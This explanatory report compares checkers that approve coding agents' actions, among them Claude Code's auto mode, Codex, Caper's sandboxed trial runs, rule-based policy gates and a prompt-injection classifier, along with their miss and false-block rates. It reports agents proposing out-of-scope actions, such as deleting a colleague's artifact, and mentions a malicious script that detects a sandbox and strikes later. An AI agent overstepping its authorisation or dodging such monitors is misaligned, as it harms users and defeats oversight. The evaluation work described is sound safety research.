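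Codex had a different weakness in that its checker approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised. The checker rates both how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged the effects small or reversible. A $5 refund to the wrong customer might pass for the same reason.

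Finally, the three agents redid all 128 tasks with the scope stated, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in the 384 runs. The share of tasks with the correct final state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often failed to finish for other reasons. Clear instructions therefore helped the agents even before a checker reviewed their actions.

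These are best-case results, because Yang and colleagues took the added rules from the answer key. Users would have to think of the rules themselves, and in Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules stopped fewer unrequested actions than people who approved each action. A shop is in a better position than a developer with a new task every hour, because it can write a rule once, such as allowing customers refunds only on their own orders, and apply it to every conversation.

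### Running a command before approving it

Even with information about what the user permitted, a checker may be unable to determine what a command will do. `make clean` usually deletes files that can be rebuilt, but a file in the project defines what the command deletes, and that could include the source code.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Caper, a system they built to check an agent's commands by running them. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command with the network disabled and records what changed. A model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

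An October test of Caper used two datasets. SABER has 682 coding tasks in which an obvious way of doing the job causes harm, such as leaking a password. YoloFS-Ext, which the testing team built, has 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for also destroys a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin's command counts as a false block.

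| Approver | SABER: tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext: tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext: safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | None possible |
| CARE (fixed rules, plus a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the report of effects | Not reported | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

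An agent sometimes avoids harm without help, so the share of tasks ending in harm is not a miss rate. The last two rows show the value of the report. Without it, a dangerous command and its twin look identical, so the model could prevent harm only by treating every command as suspicious. When asked to predict the effects, a model reduced harm to 3.9% of tasks but still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

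The auto mode row reports results for Anthropic's procedure without Anthropic's models, because Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. YoloFS-Ext focuses on the weakness that Caper addresses, but Caper also had a smaller, still clear advantage on SABER, which other researchers created. The extra step added little delay. The median approval time was 3.2 seconds, and allowed commands took about half a second longer to run in the sandbox.

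Caper can undo only what happens inside the workspace. At PocketOS, Caper's report would have shown an attempted connection to Railway, but not that the request would delete a volume. WorkOS, a software company, argues that danger to a file system is easier to recognise than danger to an API. The shop would need a test version of its payment system to rehearse a refund in the same way. A malicious script might also detect that it is in a sandbox and do damage only when it later runs outside the sandbox. If there is no rule about whose files the agent may delete, even a complete report of effects can't show whether a deletion is allowed.

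### Writing out the boundaries of a rule

Developers can also ask a checker narrower questions, such as whether a call permanently deletes data or sends a message to another person. Software then applies fixed rules to allow the call, block it or ask the user. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested how much detail these rules need. Beno works for Agent Approve, which makes the policy software in the study.

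The dataset has 2,643 invented tool calls, labelled against 28 rules. Most of the models were scoring models like Jev, which Beno calls decision models. They first received a one-sentence definition of each rule, then the same definitions with examples and counterexamples. A counterexample to permanent deletion might be moving a file to the trash.

The table gives results for three of the 23 models in this comparison, on calls Beno set aside for testing. A hazardous call counts as missed if the model detects none of its labelled hazards, and a harmless one counts as interrupted if the model wrongly applies any of 23 rules.

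| Model | Hazardous calls missed: definitions only | With examples | Harmless calls interrupted: definitions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 3.1% | 1.3% | 30.6% | 4.8% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| Clef Flash | 23.8% | 6.4% | 12.3% | 11.1% |

Given only definitions, Jev was wrong on 2.5% of the judgements where a rule did not apply, but it interrupted almost a third of harmless calls because the software checks each call against many rules. Clearer boundaries reduced both misses and interruptions, whereas changing the threshold would normally reduce one and increase the other. On 16 new scenarios, Jev's interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless calls.

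Three strong models did almost as well when Beno expressed the same boundaries in ordinary paragraphs, so the information seems to matter more than the format for these models. But part of the gain comes from labelling the calls according to the fuller boundaries, so some "misses" under the short definitions may be reasonable narrower readings. AI models also wrote and labelled the calls, and the 252 harmless ones don't measure how often the software would interrupt real work.

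The models in the main test received the proposed call but not the user's request, so a rule against permanent deletion applies equally to a deletion the user ordered and one the agent chose. These low miss rates measure how well a model recognises a type of action, which is easier than deciding whether the user authorised it.

### A classifier outside its training data

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a safety system that includes a small classifier trained on about 16,000 texts, labelled by whether they contained prompt injections. The classifier was right on 98.8% of test examples from the same collection. Fokou then used it to check agents' actions, such as writing a file or sending an email.

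In the strictest setting, the system blocked all 280 test attacks but also 18 of 50 legitimate actions (36%). The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks, and a language model that reviewed some actions caused the other four. The classifier had learned to recognise suspicious prose, and ordinary tool calls don't look like the harmless prose in its training data. Its confidence in these mistakes was 1.00, so a higher threshold would not have prevented them.

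By default, the system skips this classifier for seven types of action and sends them to the language model. With this default, it blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate actions. These results may overstate the system's accuracy, because Fokou added rules after earlier tests revealed gaps. Because the test included only 50 legitimate actions, the true rate of wrongly blocked actions could be as high as about 6%. A shop that buys a prompt-injection detector should still test it on the shop's own refund calls, even if the detector scores well on text.

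### Why the miss rates differ

The published error rates for auto mode differ by a factor of ten. The table leaves out the file edits in AmPermBench because Yang and colleagues counted only calls that reached a checker. Their 54% is therefore more fairly compared with the AmPermBench rate without file edits, which is 70%, than with the overall rate of 81%.

| Test | Bad actions in the test | Miss rate | False-block rate |
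|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4%, on ordinary calls |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not published |
| Ji and colleagues, original requests | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |

Anthropic's 52 actions came from real work, and somebody had to notice each one. AmPermBench instead deliberately places forbidden objects next to permitted ones with similar names. Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's.

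The tests also define "unauthorised" differently. An action counts as unauthorised in Anthropic's set if a person objected to it, and in AmPermBench if it affected an object outside the answer key, even if the request never mentioned the relevant limit. A checker could get a perfect score on AmPermBench's original requests only by guessing the unstated limits.

Some of the samples are very small. If the 24 actions in Claude Code were independent, a 54% miss rate would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The checker's inconsistency adds to the uncertainty. In three rounds of decisions on the same 24 actions and requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 actions.

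The product also changed between the two tests. The April test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The November test used Claude Code 2.1.311, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 5 as the checker. By then auto mode was the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The lower miss rate in November may reflect a better checker, but the newer agent also proposed different actions, so the two results don't establish that the checker improved.

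The strongest argument in Anthropic's favor is that AmPermBench consists of unusually hard requests. Claude Code's checker had a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real calls and more than 30% on the benchmark, which suggests that everyday work rarely involves such requests. When users state their limits, the checker mostly enforces them. The benchmark also discourages the agent from asking a question, which is often the right response to a vague request.

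The critics' strongest points are that people do write vague requests and that misread consent was also behind most of the misses Anthropic examined. Anthropic instructs the classifier not to treat the agent's choices as authorised by default, so it should not have approved deleting a colleague's artifact just because the request didn't forbid it.

This dispute is also relevant to Anthropic's statement that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. When a user means "only my artifacts" without saying so, no classifier can tell this from the request. The user might spot a colleague's file in a permission prompt, if the prompt showed the file's owner and the user read it. Neither AmPermBench study tested human approvers on these requests.
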